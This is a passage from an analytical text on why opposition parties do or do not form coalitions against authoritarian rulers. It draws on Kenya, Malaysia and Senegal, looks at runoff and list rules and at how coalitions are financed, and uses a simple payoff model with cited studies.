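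This helps explain why Wahman's study of 111 elections found more coalitions where opposition parties had a programme distinct from the government's. Parties that rely on patronage (jobs and favours for their own supporters) can't count on such a gain. They also have less reason to choose partners before the election, because they can negotiate afterwards with whoever has won, including the ruler. Wilfred Machage, who then chaired Kibaki's old Democratic Party, told Wahman that a party can sometimes get power "from the armpit of the devil".

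Ethnic voting also makes running alone safer. In a contest with one winner, voters usually abandon candidates who cannot win, so trailing candidates have reason to make a deal before that happens. Wahman argues that this pressure is weak where parties represent ethnic groups. Voters prefer the candidate from their own group but may not care which of the others wins, so they gain nothing by switching. A party leader who loses the election still emerges as the group's recognised spokesman.

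To test this, Wahman looked at constituencies where a trailing presidential candidate's party was one of the top two in the parliamentary race. Voters there had good reason to back the party locally and desert its leader nationally, but few did. For the seven trailing candidates between 1992 and 2007, the presidential vote averaged 87 percent of the party's parliamentary vote. The exception was Simeon Nyachae in 2002, with 41 percent, although he did as well as his party in his home region of Kisii. The measure is rough, because a popular local candidate can lift the party's vote without anyone deserting its leader. That would make desertion look more common than it was, which strengthens Wahman's point.

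Followers may also press a leader to stay in the race even if that leader is willing to withdraw. Kombo recalled that in the 1990s followers wanted "their own person" to run and put tremendous pressure on their leaders.

### Supporters who change their minds

Policy differences can also divide an alliance if supporters of one partner dislike the other more than they dislike the ruler. Gandhi and Ong, in *Committed or Conditional Democrats?*, tested this in Malaysia before the 2018 election. Four parties had formed Pakatan Harapan, the Alliance of Hope, against Barisan Nasional, the coalition that had governed for decades. The two partners furthest apart were the Democratic Action Party (DAP), a secular party with mostly Chinese and Indian support, and BERSATU, a new party committed to preferential treatment for Malays.

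Suppose the parties sit on a line, with the government at 0, BERSATU at 3 and the DAP at 10. These positions are invented, but their order follows Gandhi and Ong's. A BERSATU supporter is 3 steps from the government's policy and 7 from the DAP's, and will back a DAP-led alliance only if a change of government and any posts BERSATU would receive make up for the 4 extra steps. A DAP supporter is 7 steps from BERSATU and 10 from the government, so even a BERSATU prime minister would be an improvement.

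In August and September 2017, a telephone survey in Malaysia reached 1,277 supporters of the four allied parties. More than 90 percent said they were likely to vote for the alliance. The researchers divided them at random into three groups. The first heard only that the alliance might win if it stayed together. The second also heard that the DAP would have the most seats and supply the prime minister. The third heard the same about BERSATU. The interviewers then asked all three groups again how likely they were to vote for the alliance.

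Among BERSATU supporters, the news about the DAP lowered support for the alliance by 32 percentage points compared with the first group. DAP supporters did not abandon the alliance when they heard that BERSATU would lead it. Gandhi and Ong attribute the difference to the fact that BERSATU supporters could go back to supporting the government or vote for PAS, an Islamist opposition party outside the alliance, while DAP supporters had no similar alternative.

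Size does not seem to explain the reaction. AMANAH, a moderate Islamist party in the alliance, was also small and new, but its supporters barely reacted to the prospect of a DAP prime minister. Gandhi and Ong concede that ethnic prejudice may have played a part, but they doubt that it fully explains the reaction, because it should have made DAP supporters recoil from BERSATU too.

The experiment is good evidence that the expected leader matters, but weaker evidence about why. The researchers randomly assigned the messages but could not assign the alternatives open to each party's supporters, and BERSATU and DAP supporters differed in many other ways. Fewer than 6 percent of the people contacted took part, and each group contained only about 100 BERSATU supporters. Telling an interviewer that one might desert an alliance is also easier than deserting it.

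The alliance's leaders acted as though the danger was real, announcing in January 2018 that BERSATU's leader, Mahathir Mohamad, would be prime minister if they won. No Malaysian opposition alliance had named its top ministers before an election until then. The alliance won 113 seats, one more than it needed for a majority. Gandhi and Ong estimate that if 30 percent of BERSATU's voters had left, the alliance would have lost 5 to 12 of the 40 constituencies it took from the government. The estimate assumes that BERSATU's voters were spread evenly, but losing even five seats would have left the alliance without a majority.

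### Weak rulers and necessary partners

These calculations depend on what party leaders believe about the ruler and about one another. *Opposing Power* (Ong, 2022) compares the Philippines with South Korea in the late 1980s, and Malaysia with Singapore from 1965 to 2020. In Ong's account, the two perceptions that matter most are that the regime is vulnerable and that the opposition parties depend on each other for victory (9DASHLINE, *In Conversation with Dr Elvin Ong*, 2023). In the inequality, a vulnerable regime raises *p*, and mutual dependence lowers *a* because a leader who needs allies to win gives up little chance of the presidency by standing aside.

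The distinction explains why a weak ruler may still face a divided opposition. In South Korea in 1987, each Kim could reasonably hope to win alone. A candidate who put that chance at 30 percent would value running at 30 points on the scale used for Odinga. A junior post worth 30 points would match this only if the coalition were certain to win and the promise were certain to be kept. In the Philippines, by contrast, Corazon Aquino had a large popular following and Salvador Laurel led the largest opposition party. Laurel agreed to support Aquino against President Ferdinand Marcos, who fell from power within weeks of the 1986 election.

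An explanation based on perceptions can become circular if the main evidence that leaders believed they needed each other is that they united. Wahman's analysis of 104 authoritarian elections between 1989 and 2004 avoids this problem. Coalitions were especially closely associated with the government's economic performance and the opposition parties' policy positions. Electoral institutions again mattered little, particularly in countries with little experience of elections. The economic result fits Ong's first condition, but the study has no comparable measure of mutual dependence.

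### Do parties learn to cooperate?

If misjudgement keeps parties apart, repeated defeats might correct it. Ajwang and Lugano (2025), in *From political novices to strategists*, argue that elections in sub-Saharan Africa do this in two ways. Each result shows publicly how much support every leader has, which makes it easier to agree on who should lead an alliance. Leaders also become better at negotiating, coordinating and campaigning across ethnic lines. They describe the process as gradual and dependent on local conditions.

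Kenya's record is mixed. The table uses Wahman's figures for the share of votes won by candidates who finished third or lower, a simple measure of how far voters and parties failed to coordinate.

| Election | Presidential vote | Parliamentary vote, average constituency |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 38.5% | 9.7% |
| 1997 | 28.5% | 10.6% |
| 2002 | 6.5% | 12.6% |
| 2007 | 9.5% | 25.3% |

The presidential figures are consistent with learning, but the parliamentary figures rose over the same period, which Wahman takes as evidence against it. The rise is better evidence against learning by voters than against learning by party leaders, whose skills are Ajwang and Lugano's main concern. The large presidential alliances helped to split the parliamentary vote, because politicians who failed to win an alliance's nomination often ran for a small party instead.

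Kenya's opposition leaders did not unite after their defeat in 1992. They split further before 1997, having seen how well an ethnic base could serve them, and Odinga's later deal with Moi rewarded that choice. When they united in 2002, Moi was barred from standing again and KANU politicians were fighting over who would succeed him. Experience may have made the bargain easier, but one case is not enough to establish whether it mattered more than KANU's weakness.

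Parties can also learn to distrust each other. In Malaysia, PAS and the DAP formed two alliances that collapsed over the place of religion in politics, and PAS refused to join the alliance that won in 2018. Repeated alliances should make promises more credible, since a party that cheats its partners will find it harder to recruit new ones, but only if parties expect to last. Gandhi and Ong note that commitments are especially difficult for opposition parties with short time horizons and little reputation to protect, citing a 2013 study by Gandhi and Ora John Reuter of coalitions in non-democratic elections.

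The Conversation's *Kenya's political elites switch parties with every election* describes how politicians still form coalitions hastily on the eve of a vote, after 30 years of competitive politics. Much of what past elections revealed was about individual leaders, and that information can become outdated. Raila Odinga ran for president five times, so potential partners had a good idea of how many votes he could bring. He died suddenly in October 2025, and divisions emerged within his party, the Orange Democratic Movement. In July 2026, with a general election due in August 2027, RANE's *Kenyan opposition struggles to unite against Ruto ahead of 2027 elections* described the opposition to President William Ruto as still fragmented.

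## How electoral rules change the incentive to unite, as seen in Senegal

Electoral rules affect when party leaders must decide whether to form an alliance and how much they give up by joining one. Some rules force them to choose before the vote, while others let them compete first and bargain once they know the results. Senegal is useful for comparing these rules because it has tried so many. The Socialist Party, which governed from independence in 1960 until 2000, changed the electoral system repeatedly, sometimes to keep its opponents apart.

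### One round or two

In a single-round plurality election, the candidate with the most votes wins, however small their share. This gives the opposition as a whole a strong reason to unite, but uniting requires all but one of its leaders to withdraw before the vote, when nobody knows for certain which of them is strongest.

A runoff lets opposition parties postpone deciding whom to unite behind. If nobody wins a majority, the two leading candidates meet in a second round, so a ruler with 36 percent of the vote cannot win outright, even if the other 64 percent is divided. The first round works like an opposition primary, showing which challenger is strongest so that the others can endorse that candidate.

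Candidates also give up less by joining an alliance once they are out of the race. In the invented example of Kibaki and Odinga, running alone was worth 8 points to Odinga: 5 for parliamentary seats and standing among Luo voters, and 3 for the chance of a deal with the ruler. If Kenya had held a runoff and Odinga had come third, he would have kept the first 5 points whatever he did next. Joining Kibaki would have meant giving up only the possible deal, so he would have joined in three of the example's four situations instead of one.

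The prospect of a second round also tempts more politicians to run in the first. Gandhi argues that second place becomes worth winning and that candidates who finish lower can trade their endorsement for benefits. In Gandhi's data on authoritarian presidential elections, a runoff rule was associated with roughly 34 to 44 percent more opposition candidates, depending on the model, though only the larger estimate was statistically significant. The strongest challenger's share of the vote was not significantly smaller under runoff rules, so the extra candidates may mostly have been minor ones.

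### Compete first, unite later

Senegal's presidential elections show how a runoff can help an opposition and how a ruler can avoid a runoff. The table gives percentages of the vote.

| Year | Ruling side, first round | Leading challenger, first round | All others | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Diouf 58.4 | Wade 32.0 | 9.6 | None |
| 2000 | Diouf 41.3 | Wade 31.0 | 27.7 | Wade 58.5, Diouf 41.5 |
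| 2007 | Wade 55.9 | Seck 14.9 | 29.2 | None |
| 2012 | Wade 34.8 | Sall 26.5 | 38.7 | Sall 65.8, Wade 34.2 |
| 2024 | Ba 35.8 | Faye 54.3 | 9.9 | None |

When Senegal voted in 2000, Abdou Diouf had been president since 1981. Abdoulaye Wade, leader of the Senegalese Democratic Party (PDS), had first run against the Socialists in 1978. The third serious candidate was Moustapha Niasse, a former foreign minister who had left the ruling party. Before the first round, according to the reference publisher EBSCO, Wade and Niasse agreed that whichever of them came third would ask his supporters to vote for the other. Wade also promised to make Niasse prime minister. Neither had to concede in advance that he was the weaker candidate, as one of them would have had to do to unite in a single-round election.

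Niasse came third with 16.8 percent, according to ElectionGuide, and endorsed Wade. Diouf would have won a single-round election with the same votes. If Niasse had withdrawn before such an election, Wade would have needed at least 62 percent of Niasse's voters to win if the rest stayed home, or 81 percent if the rest chose Diouf. An early alliance might have won him that many, but the two men would first have had to agree on who should withdraw.

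In 2012 Wade was the incumbent, and his former prime minister, Macky Sall, overtook him in the same way. Niasse again came third, with 13 percent. Kelly, a political scientist who had spent 15 months in Senegal, reports in *Senegal* (2012) that all the first-round losers joined Sall. Sall's share rose by 39.3 percentage points between the rounds, slightly more than the eliminated candidates' combined share. In 2000 Wade's gain had almost exactly matched the combined share of that year's eliminated candidates. These totals are consistent with nearly complete transfers of support, but they do not show how individuals voted, because some people may have switched sides or voted in only one round.

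### What can go wrong between the rounds

A ruler who wins a majority in the first round avoids a runoff against a united opposition. In 2007 Wade won outright with 55.9 percent, according to ElectionGuide's *Election for Senegalese Presidency*. The opposition's combined votes would not have beaten him, so a joint candidate could have forced a runoff only by winning over some of Wade's voters or bringing new ones to the polls. Leaders who wait for the second round to unite have little chance to do either.

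When there is a second round, the ruler can also bid for the support of eliminated candidates. In the example above, Odinga had a one-in-three chance of a deal worth 9 points. A ruler who badly needs votes might grant all 9 points in advance, and Odinga would then join Kibaki in only one of the four situations.

In Benin, also in West Africa, candidates have traded their support both to defeat an authoritarian incumbent and to return him to power. Creevey, Ngomo and Vengroff (2005), in *Party Politics and Different Paths to Democratic Transitions*, describe how politicians with a regional following enter the first round to show how many votes they control, then bargain with the two finalists. In 1991 Nicéphore Soglo beat the incumbent, Mathieu Kérékou, in the runoff with 67.6 percent of the vote. By 1996 some of Soglo's allies had moved to Kérékou, who returned to power with 54 percent. In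 the southern district of Ouémé, Kérékou's share rose from 9 to 69 percent.

Voters do not always follow such deals. Djibo Ka, a former interior minister who came fourth in the first round of Senegal's 2000 presidential election with 7.1 percent, backed Diouf in the second round, but Diouf's share hardly moved.

The bargaining is also hurried, and the finalist has a strong incentive to promise more than he means to deliver. Before the 2012 election, opposition parties, unions and civic groups had drawn up a charter of democratic reforms after consultations across Senegal. Sall had taken no part in this and, according to Kelly, publicly accepted the charter's conclusions only after the first round, when he needed allies. Even then he opposed abolishing the senate, which the charter had criticised.

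### Lists, blocs and thresholds

Proportional representation gives parties much less reason to unite before a parliamentary election. If three parties win 10 percent each, they get about 30 percent of the seats whether they run together or apart. Running apart lets each keep its own name and choose its own candidates, and they can still form a coalition afterwards.

From 1983, Senegal elected half of its National Assembly by proportional representation from national lists. The other half came from the departments, the country's administrative districts, where the party with the most votes took every seat. This second method heavily favours the largest party. In 1998 the Socialists won 50.2 percent of the vote and 93 of the 140 seats.

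Opposition parties could have responded by dividing the departments between them, but a party that stood aside in a department would also have lost its list votes there, because each voter cast a single vote that counted both in the department and towards the national list. For example, a party with 5 percent of the national vote can expect about 3.5 of 70 list seats. If it stands aside for an ally in the departments where half its supporters live, it can expect only about 1.75. Creevey and colleagues argue that this gave opposition parties a reason to run separately in as many places as possible.

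A threshold can restore the incentive to unite. If a list needs 5 percent of the vote to win any seats, three parties with 4 percent each get nothing separately but qualify together with 12 percent. A government can cancel this advantage by setting a higher threshold for alliances. Hungary, for example, requires 5 percent from a single party, 10 percent from a joint list of two parties and 15 percent from a list of three or more, so the same three parties would fall short even together. In Senegal, by contrast, a party won a seat in 1993 with 1 percent of the vote.

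Other thresholds are financial. A party in Senegal needed 15 deputies to form an official parliamentary group, which brought it considerable resources. The PDS had 18 after the 1978 election but only 8 after 1983. Presidential candidates also pay a deposit, and under the rules of the 1990s they lost it if they won less than 5 percent of the vote. The government doubled the deposit in 1998, which discouraged some of the smallest parties. By 2012 it was almost $130,000, but Kelly reports allegations that Wade had paid it for some of the other candidates, which would have made it less effective at keeping minor candidates out.

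### Rules designed to keep opponents apart

When Diouf became president in 1981, the law allowed only four parties, each with an official ideology. This made Wade's PDS the obvious choice for anyone who opposed the government. Diouf removed the limit. This was partly liberalization, but Creevey and colleagues write that he recognised the threat of an opposition united behind Wade. The 1983 reforms then let parties compete but barred them from forming electoral alliances. That year Diouf won 85 percent of the vote against several challengers, and the opposition took only 9 of the 120 seats in parliament.

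The opposition later won a concession that made a runoff more likely. After violent protests over the 1988 election, Diouf brought Wade into a short-lived unity government, which negotiated a new electoral code. To win in the first round, a presidential candidate now needed a majority of the votes cast and the support of at least 25 percent of registered voters. Opposition leaders hoped that low turnout would force a second round in which they could unite. In 1993 Diouf won in the first round with the support of about 30 percent of registered voters.

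The Socialists would not have met the registered-voter requirement in 1998. They won 50.2 percent of the vote in that year's parliamentary election, but turnout was 45 percent, so their share of registered voters was less than 23 percent. That summer the government abolished the requirement, so that a bare majority would be enough at any turnout. The change did not help Diouf in 2000, when he fell far short of a majority.

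In 2011, Wade proposed a more drastic change, a constitutional amendment that would have let a candidate win in the first round with only 25 percent of the vote. Protesters surrounded the National Assembly, and the amendment failed. Under the proposed rule, Wade would have won with the votes cast in 2012. To stop him, Niasse would have had to withdraw before the vote and bring at least 64 percent of his supporters to Sall, even if none of the rest voted for Wade.

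These episodes fit Wahman's finding that the ruler's weakness predicts coalitions better than electoral rules do. Diouf's rules worked while his party was strong. Creevey and colleagues argue that the rules also damaged the Socialists in the long term, because each reform aggravated rivalries within the party, and Ka and Niasse both left before the 2000 election.

### Voting for president and parliament together

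When a country elects its president and parliament on the same day, a party leader may run for president mainly to attract attention to the party's parliamentary candidates. If the leader withdraws, the party could lose seats. But the parties also have more to trade, since one can take the presidential candidacy and another a larger share of the constituencies.

Gandhi considers both possibilities and concludes that holding the elections close together makes bargaining harder. The estimates seem to suggest the opposite. The strongest challenger won about 8 percentage points more when a legislative election was held within 12 months of the presidential one, and Gandhi treats a larger share for that candidate as a sign of coordination. But the number of opposition candidates hardly differed, so something other than bargaining may explain the higher share. The 12-month measure also groups elections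 held on the same day with those held several months apart.

Senegal lengthened the presidential term from five years to seven in the early 1990s, which separated the presidential and parliamentary elections. No parliamentary seats were at stake when Niasse endorsed Wade in 2000, so his party lost no seats by supporting another party's candidate. The Socialists still controlled parliament after Wade's victory, and the partners did not have to settle how to share its seats until 2001.

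### Religious leaders who stopped delivering votes

A runoff does little for an opposition if the ruler can rely on large blocs of voters to win in the first round. In Senegal such blocs came from the Muslim brotherhoods, whose religious leaders, the marabouts, had traded political support for state favours since colonial times. The most important ally was the caliph, or head, of the Mouride brotherhood. Audrain (2004), in *Du « “ndigël” avorté » au Parti de la vérité*, recounts that the caliph told his followers to vote for Diouf in 1983 and 1988. A new caliph took over in 1990 and decided to stay out of worldly affairs.

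*Senegal* (Mbow, 2008) gives a different chronology, in which the caliph still called for a vote for Diouf in 1993 but most Mourides strongly disapproved. Under either chronology, the caliph's voting instructions had lost much of their force by 1993. Diouf still won comfortably that year, so this change alone cannot explain his defeat in 2000.

The caliph's silence allowed lesser marabouts to offer politicians their own endorsements, and the competing instructions weakened one another. On 31 December 1999, a lesser marabout, Cheikh Modou Kara, tried to endorse Diouf before thousands of young disciples in a Dakar stadium. They booed and whistled until Diouf's campaign director left. Earlier that year, researchers surveyed 4,877 people in the two regions that contain the main brotherhoods' holy cities. Although 55 percent said they ignored religious leaders' voting instructions, 59 percent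 saw no separation between religion and politics. Audrain therefore thinks that Kara's disciples were rejecting Diouf's government rather than their marabout's involvement in politics.

The truce broke down just before the 2007 election, when the caliph said on television that Wade, if re-elected, would finish modernising the Mourides' holy city. Mbow thinks this sounded like an order to vote for Wade. In 2012 the most senior marabouts were neutral again, and Wade spent much of the time between the rounds courting minor ones. The World (2016) describes how one of them, Cheikh Béthio Thioune, told tens of thousands of disciples that a dead leader had ordered Wade's re-election in a dream. Wade's share of the vote fell slightly in the second round.

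The marabouts' influence is hard to separate from that of the opposition's alliance. A Senegalese scholar quoted by Audrain considers voters' disregard for the marabouts' instructions a more fundamental cause of the 2000 turnover than the other parties' support for Wade. Vengroff and Magala (2001), in *Democratic reform, transition and consolidation*, reject any single dominant cause. The two changes probably reinforced each other, since Niasse's endorsement mattered more once voters felt free to follow it.

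### How authoritarian was Senegal?

Scholars disagree about whether Senegal's 2000 and 2012 elections took place under authoritarian rule. Before the 2000 turnover, many called Senegal a "quasi-democracy", and Galvan (2001), in *Francophone Africa in Flux*, describes it as one of Africa's most liberal regimes. Wahman, however, discusses its winning coalition alongside Kenya's in a study of electoral authoritarianism. The disagreement is sharper for 2012. Kelly classes Senegal under Wade as competitive authoritarian, citing his packing of the constitutional court, attacks on journalists and deadly repression of protests. *Continuity and Change in Senegalese Party Politics* instead presents the 2012 elections as confirmation that the country was one of the continent's most stable democracies.

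By 2024 Senegal looked more like a strained democracy. The Standard's *African elections often lack a crucial component* counts it among Africa's most democratic countries that year, but the authorities had kept the leading opposition politician, Ousmane Sonko, off the ballot. Disqualifying candidates is a common way to narrow the field before an election, according to Good Authority. Sonko's party put forward Bassirou Diomaye Faye, who left prison ten days before the vote. Faye won 54.3 percent in the first round against 35.8 percent for Amadou Ba, the ruling coalition's candidate. Sonko's supporters had a single substitute, and the opposition did not need a second round to unite.

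The 2024 election is therefore weak evidence about alliances against authoritarian rulers. The 2000 and 2012 elections are better evidence, but mainly about regimes where the government will publish a result it dislikes. Diouf and Wade both let the count show that they had fallen short of a majority. A ruler willing to falsify the count has to add only enough votes to pass 50 percent in the first round, which denies the opposition the chance to unite in a second. In Peru in 2000, Fujimori's official first-round share was 49.9 percent.

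## Who pays for an opposition coalition

Opposition coalitions cost money long before they bring the rewards of office. A presidential candidate has to hire staff, hold rallies and travel long distances. *Financing Africa's democratic opposition* (Arriola 2014) explains that in many African countries the candidate must also pay politicians from other ethnic groups for their endorsements. Those politicians have spent their own money building a following and are unlikely to hand over its votes for just a promise. A sitting president can pay them from the state treasury, but a challenger needs private money.

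Payment is a way around the commitment problem, because cash paid before the election keeps its value even if the candidate loses or breaks a promise. If *m* is the payment, a party leader should join when

*p* × *s* × *k* + *m* > *a*

In the invented example of Kibaki and Odinga, running alone was worth 8 points to Odinga. Against a strong ruler, and with a promise that was 40 percent reliable, Kibaki's offer was worth 2.4 points, so he would have needed to add just over 5.6 in cash to win Odinga's endorsement. Against a weak ruler, the same offer was worth 7.2, and just over 0.8 in cash would have been enough. Endorsements are therefore much cheaper when the ruler already looks likely to lose.

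### How Kibaki paid for endorsements

According to Arriola's *Multiethnic Coalitions in Africa*, Kibaki had neither a national party nor a reputation as a reformer when he ran for president of Kenya in 2002, but he had money. His advisers, who included prominent businessmen and former directors of state companies, raised funds from Kenyan businesses. The campaign used the money to secure public endorsements, first from local notables and eventually from national politicians. This account is based on interviews that Arriola held in Nairobi in 2008.

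Businesspeople will finance an opposition only if their businesses can survive the ruler's retaliation. *Financial Institutions* (2018), a later chapter by Arriola, describes how Africa's first leaders after independence set up "financial reprisal regimes". Governments owned banks, steered credit towards favoured sectors and restricted access to foreign currency. An importer who gave money to the opposition could lose the loans or foreign currency the business needed.

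Some governments controlled finance more tightly than others. Arriola traces the difference to whether the founding president's ethnic group grew crops for export. If it did, the president had little reason to fear private banks, which mostly enriched his own supporters. Takai (2013), reviewing *Multiethnic Coalitions in Africa*, explains how this applies to Kenya and Cameroon. Kenya's first president, Jomo Kenyatta, was from the Kikuyu, who grew crops for export, and his government let businesses borrow from a range of banks. Cameroon's first president, Ahmadou Ahidjo, had no such base and controlled finance much more closely.

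The economic crisis of the 1980s put both systems under strain, and foreign lenders began to demand financial reform in return for help. Moi's government in Kenya was short of cash and agreed, but Cameroon's government had oil revenue and refused. Kenyan businesses then gained more access to credit, until they were independent enough to fund the opposition. Access to credit fell sharply in Cameroon, where businesses had to stay on good terms with President Paul Biya.

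In *Opposition Bargaining across Ethnic Cleavages*, Arriola (2012) compares opposition coalition talks in Kenya and Cameroon. By their third multiparty contest, both oppositions had already lost by running separately. Kenya's parties agreed on Kibaki as their candidate in 2002, while Cameroon's negotiated at length before the 2004 election but stayed divided. Arriola attributes the difference to business donations, which he thinks help most when donors concentrate them on a few politicians.

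But the two elections also differed in that Moi could not stand again in Kenya in 2002, whereas Biya was on the ballot in Cameroon in 2004. Kenya's opposition had split in 1997, even though financial reform was already under way. Businesses may have needed several more years to become independent, but Moi's departure explains the timing of the 2002 coalition at least as well.

### The test across Africa

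Arriola also tested the argument on 85 contested elections for president or prime minister in sub-Saharan Africa between 1990 and 2005. He counted a coalition if it represented more than one ethnic group or region and backed a single candidate before the first round of voting, so Niasse's endorsement of Wade between the rounds in Senegal would not have counted by itself. Oppositions formed 32 such coalitions, which account for 15 of the 27 turnovers in the period. On these figures, 47 percent of coalitions won, compared with about 23 percent of oppositions without one. Feldman and McCoy found almost the same gap between full coalitions and none, and the same doubts about whether the coalitions caused the wins apply here.

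Takai points out that accurate data on business donations do not exist, so Arriola had to use indirect measures to explain where coalitions formed. These were the number of commercial banks, the amount of credit going to the private sector, and how long the president of the chamber of commerce had held the post. A long tenure suggested that business was not independent of the ruler.

*Capital and Opposition in Africa* (Arriola 2013) reports that more banks and more private credit made a coalition significantly more likely. *Multiethnic Opposition Coalitions in African Elections* (Arriola 2012) finds that the financial measures predicted coalitions more consistently than electoral rules or ethnic divisions did. The weak result for electoral rules agrees with Wahman's. But the statistics link only freer finance and coalitions. The evidence for the steps in between, that firms gave money to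 candidates and candidates passed it on to ethnic leaders, comes from the case studies.

Money for endorsements is also of limited use when the ruler is far ahead. Arriola looked at 74 contested African presidential elections between 1985 and 2005 that the ruling side won. The three leading challengers together had more votes than the winner in only nine, and came within 10 percentage points in another 22. In the other 43, a coalition would have needed many new voters in addition to the challengers' existing supporters.

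### The ruling party's money in Mexico

An opposition can also gain ground because the ruler has less to spend. Kenneth Greene, a political scientist who studied the fall of Mexico's PRI, argues that dominant parties last because they treat public resources as their own. According to Greene (2007), in *Conclusions and Implications*, they use the money to saturate the media and pay for many canvassers and favours for voters. This advantage also makes a career in opposition unattractive, because anyone who joins a challenger gives up the benefits of belonging to the ruling party.

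Mexico's government began to lose these resources after an economic crisis in 1982, when it cut the bureaucracy and sold state companies. Greene (2007) calculates in *Constrained to the Core* that state companies' share of the economy was 20 percent smaller by the 1988 election than in 1982, 37 percent smaller by 1991 and 60 percent smaller by 1994. This left the PRI with fewer means of buying back disappointed voters. Its solid support fell from 60 percent of the electorate in 1983 to 32 percent in the late 1990s, though many of those it lost became independents instead of joining another party.

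This mechanism can work even if the opposition stays divided and raises no more money. If a ruling party spends 100 million and its rivals spend 10 million, halving the ruling party's budget cuts its advantage from tenfold to fivefold. Doubling the opposition's budget would do the same. Financial reform of the kind Arriola studied may do some of both, since a government that gives up its banks can no longer use them to grant favours or to punish.

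However, selling state companies does not always end their role in politics. Buyers may owe their fortunes to the ruler and donate in return. The PRI was reportedly still receiving illicit state funds in the early 1990s, when privatization was well advanced. Private wealth does not make a donor safe either, as Khodorkovsky's imprisonment in Russia showed.

### Strong oppositions or weak rulers?

Freer finance might be only a sign of a weak ruler, as Arriola's own history suggests. *The Liberalization of Capital* (2012), a chapter of his book, explains that African leaders gave up control of credit when they could no longer sustain it without outside help and donors had begun to attach conditions to that help. A government in that position has less patronage to distribute and is more exposed to foreign pressure for fair elections. Its opponents have better prospects, and endorsements cost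 them less, as the example of Odinga shows. Coalitions could therefore become more common after financial reform even if business gave the opposition nothing.

Arriola's partial answer is that need alone did not decide which governments reformed. Governments that had managed business mainly by offering it credit, as Kenya's had, gave up less by reforming than those that had relied on restrictions, as Cameroon's had. That difference went back to independence, long before anyone could know which rulers would be weak in the 1990s. The comparison is still not a clean natural experiment, because communities that grew export crops, such as Kibaki's own Kikuyu, had wealth of their own with which to back a challenger. Oil also complicates the comparison, because it both let Cameroon's government refuse reform and gave it money to spend on staying in power.

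In Takai's summary of the regressions, coalitions were more likely where the economy was growing faster. The ruler's weakness alone does not easily explain this result, since slower growth should make a ruler less popular and coalitions more likely. Growth may matter because it leaves businesses with more money to give. The same summary lists oil exports and high government spending as factors that made coalitions less likely, which fits both Arriola's theory and the view that coalitions form against rulers with little to spend.

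Greene's argument faces a similar problem, because the crisis that led Mexico to sell its companies also made voters angry. In a 1986 poll, 89 percent of respondents called the economy bad or very bad, and 76 percent in 1988 thought the opposition would manage it at least as well as the PRI. Evidence from Mexico alone cannot separate the effect of that anger from the effect of lost patronage. *The Political Economy of Authoritarian Single-Party Dominance* (Greene 2010) therefore compares election results across countries and over time. Dominant parties survived poor economic performance but lost once privatization had put public resources out of their reach. This is good evidence that a bad economy alone is not enough to defeat a dominant party, but weaker evidence that privatization causes the defeat, since a party may sell state companies because its hold on power is already weakening.

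Money probably helps oppositions, especially when the ruler is already vulnerable. Neither author's evidence gives much reason to expect banking reform to produce a winning coalition against a secure ruler.

### Small donors and emigrants

Arriola concentrates on business because most African voters are too poor to donate. In richer countries, a party can ask its supporters for donations. Tisza, the party that defeated Orbán in Hungary in 2026, raised money by selling supporters "change-the-system cards". A ruler can ruin one large donor with a tax inspection but can hardly inspect every small donor. Small donations are also a public sign of support, unlike money from a tycoon.

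Small donations tend to go to a party or leader that people are already enthusiastic about, so they arrive late and do little for an alliance of unpopular parties. A candidate may also find it awkward to spend supporters' gifts on another politician's endorsement. And a party that collects money from thousands of people has to keep donor records, and a leak could expose public employees and government contractors to reprisals.

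Emigrants can often afford to give more than their relatives at home, and the ruler has no control over their jobs or bank loans. But their money crosses a border, so the government can portray it as foreign interference and may be able to ban it. It can also put some pressure on donors who have family or property in the country.

### Foreign aid in Serbia

Western governments and foundations spent heavily on the opponents of the Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milošević, before he lost the election of September 2000. *Ousting Foreign Strongmen*, a Carnegie policy brief by Thomas Carothers (2001), puts American public and private spending on democracy programmes for Serbia at about $40 million from mid-1999 to late 2000. European aid was probably about the same or slightly less. Adjusted for population, the American spending alone would equal more than $1 billion in the United States.

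Two other figures from the time cannot simply be added to Carothers's estimate, because one was a plan for later years and the other may already be part of the total. Democracy Now!, an American news programme, reported in September 2000 that the US government planned to give $77 million over the following three years to groups supporting the opposition. Freedom House, an American organisation that promotes democracy, awarded $747,000 in smaller grants under one agreement with the US aid agency.

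Little of this aid resembled the payments Arriola describes in Kenya. American party institutes trained more than 5,000 opposition activists in campaigning and more than 10,000 in election monitoring, and used polls to advise party leaders on strategy. Donors also supported independent media, civic groups and a drive to increase turnout. Opposition-run towns received money for roads, schools and other services, to show voters what a change of national government might bring. Most of the aid raised the chance of winning, *p* in the inequality, rather than paying leaders directly to stand aside.

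American officials liked to claim that their polls had persuaded Serbian leaders to unite. Carothers is sceptical, because opposition politicians had been trying to form coalitions throughout the 1990s. The alliance of 2000 was not much broader than some earlier ones, and the two largest opposition parties never settled their differences. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) thinks the aid did help to build and sustain the coalition, but agrees that Serbian organisations were mainly responsible for events.

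Western money also weakened the opposition's credibility somewhat. Milošević called its parties paid agents of the West. The charge did less harm than it might have because their presidential candidate, Vojislav Koštunica, was an outspoken nationalist who kept his distance from Western aid, even though his campaign received plenty of it. The subject remained sensitive after the victory. Opposition leaders thanked officials when they visited Washington, but in December 2000 Zoran Đinđić, one of the most prominent of them, told a Serbian newspaper that the campaign's only outside help had been some training in election monitoring, which it had not requested.

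### Cutting off the money

Milošević tried to stop the aid by keeping most foreign democracy workers out of the country, so they sent money through offshore accounts and couriers. Because they could not bring in the usual foreign consultants, they spent more on small grants to local groups, which Carothers thinks made the aid more effective. Other rulers turned to legislation. When Western organisations increased their work in Zimbabwe, President Robert Mugabe called for a ban on foreign aid to political parties.

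In December 2023, Hungary's parliament passed the Act on the Protection of National Sovereignty, under which candidates and the organisations behind them risked up to three years in prison for using foreign money in an election campaign. The act also created an office to investigate groups suspected of serving foreign interests. The act followed a dispute over the 2022 election. After that election, Péter Márki-Zay, the opposition's joint candidate for prime minister, said that his movement had received money from Action for Democracy, a US-based non-profit. Hungarian law already barred parties from taking foreign donations, but his movement was not a party.

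Many democracies also ban foreign money in elections, and the reasons for doing so apply whoever governs. But where the ruling party campaigns with the state's resources, a ban removes one of the few ways the opposition can match them. Tisza could still raise money from Hungarians at home, but an opposition in a poor country where voters have little to give and businesses depend on the ruler for credit might have no other donors.

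## Defections from the ruling party in Kenya 2002 and Malaysia 2018

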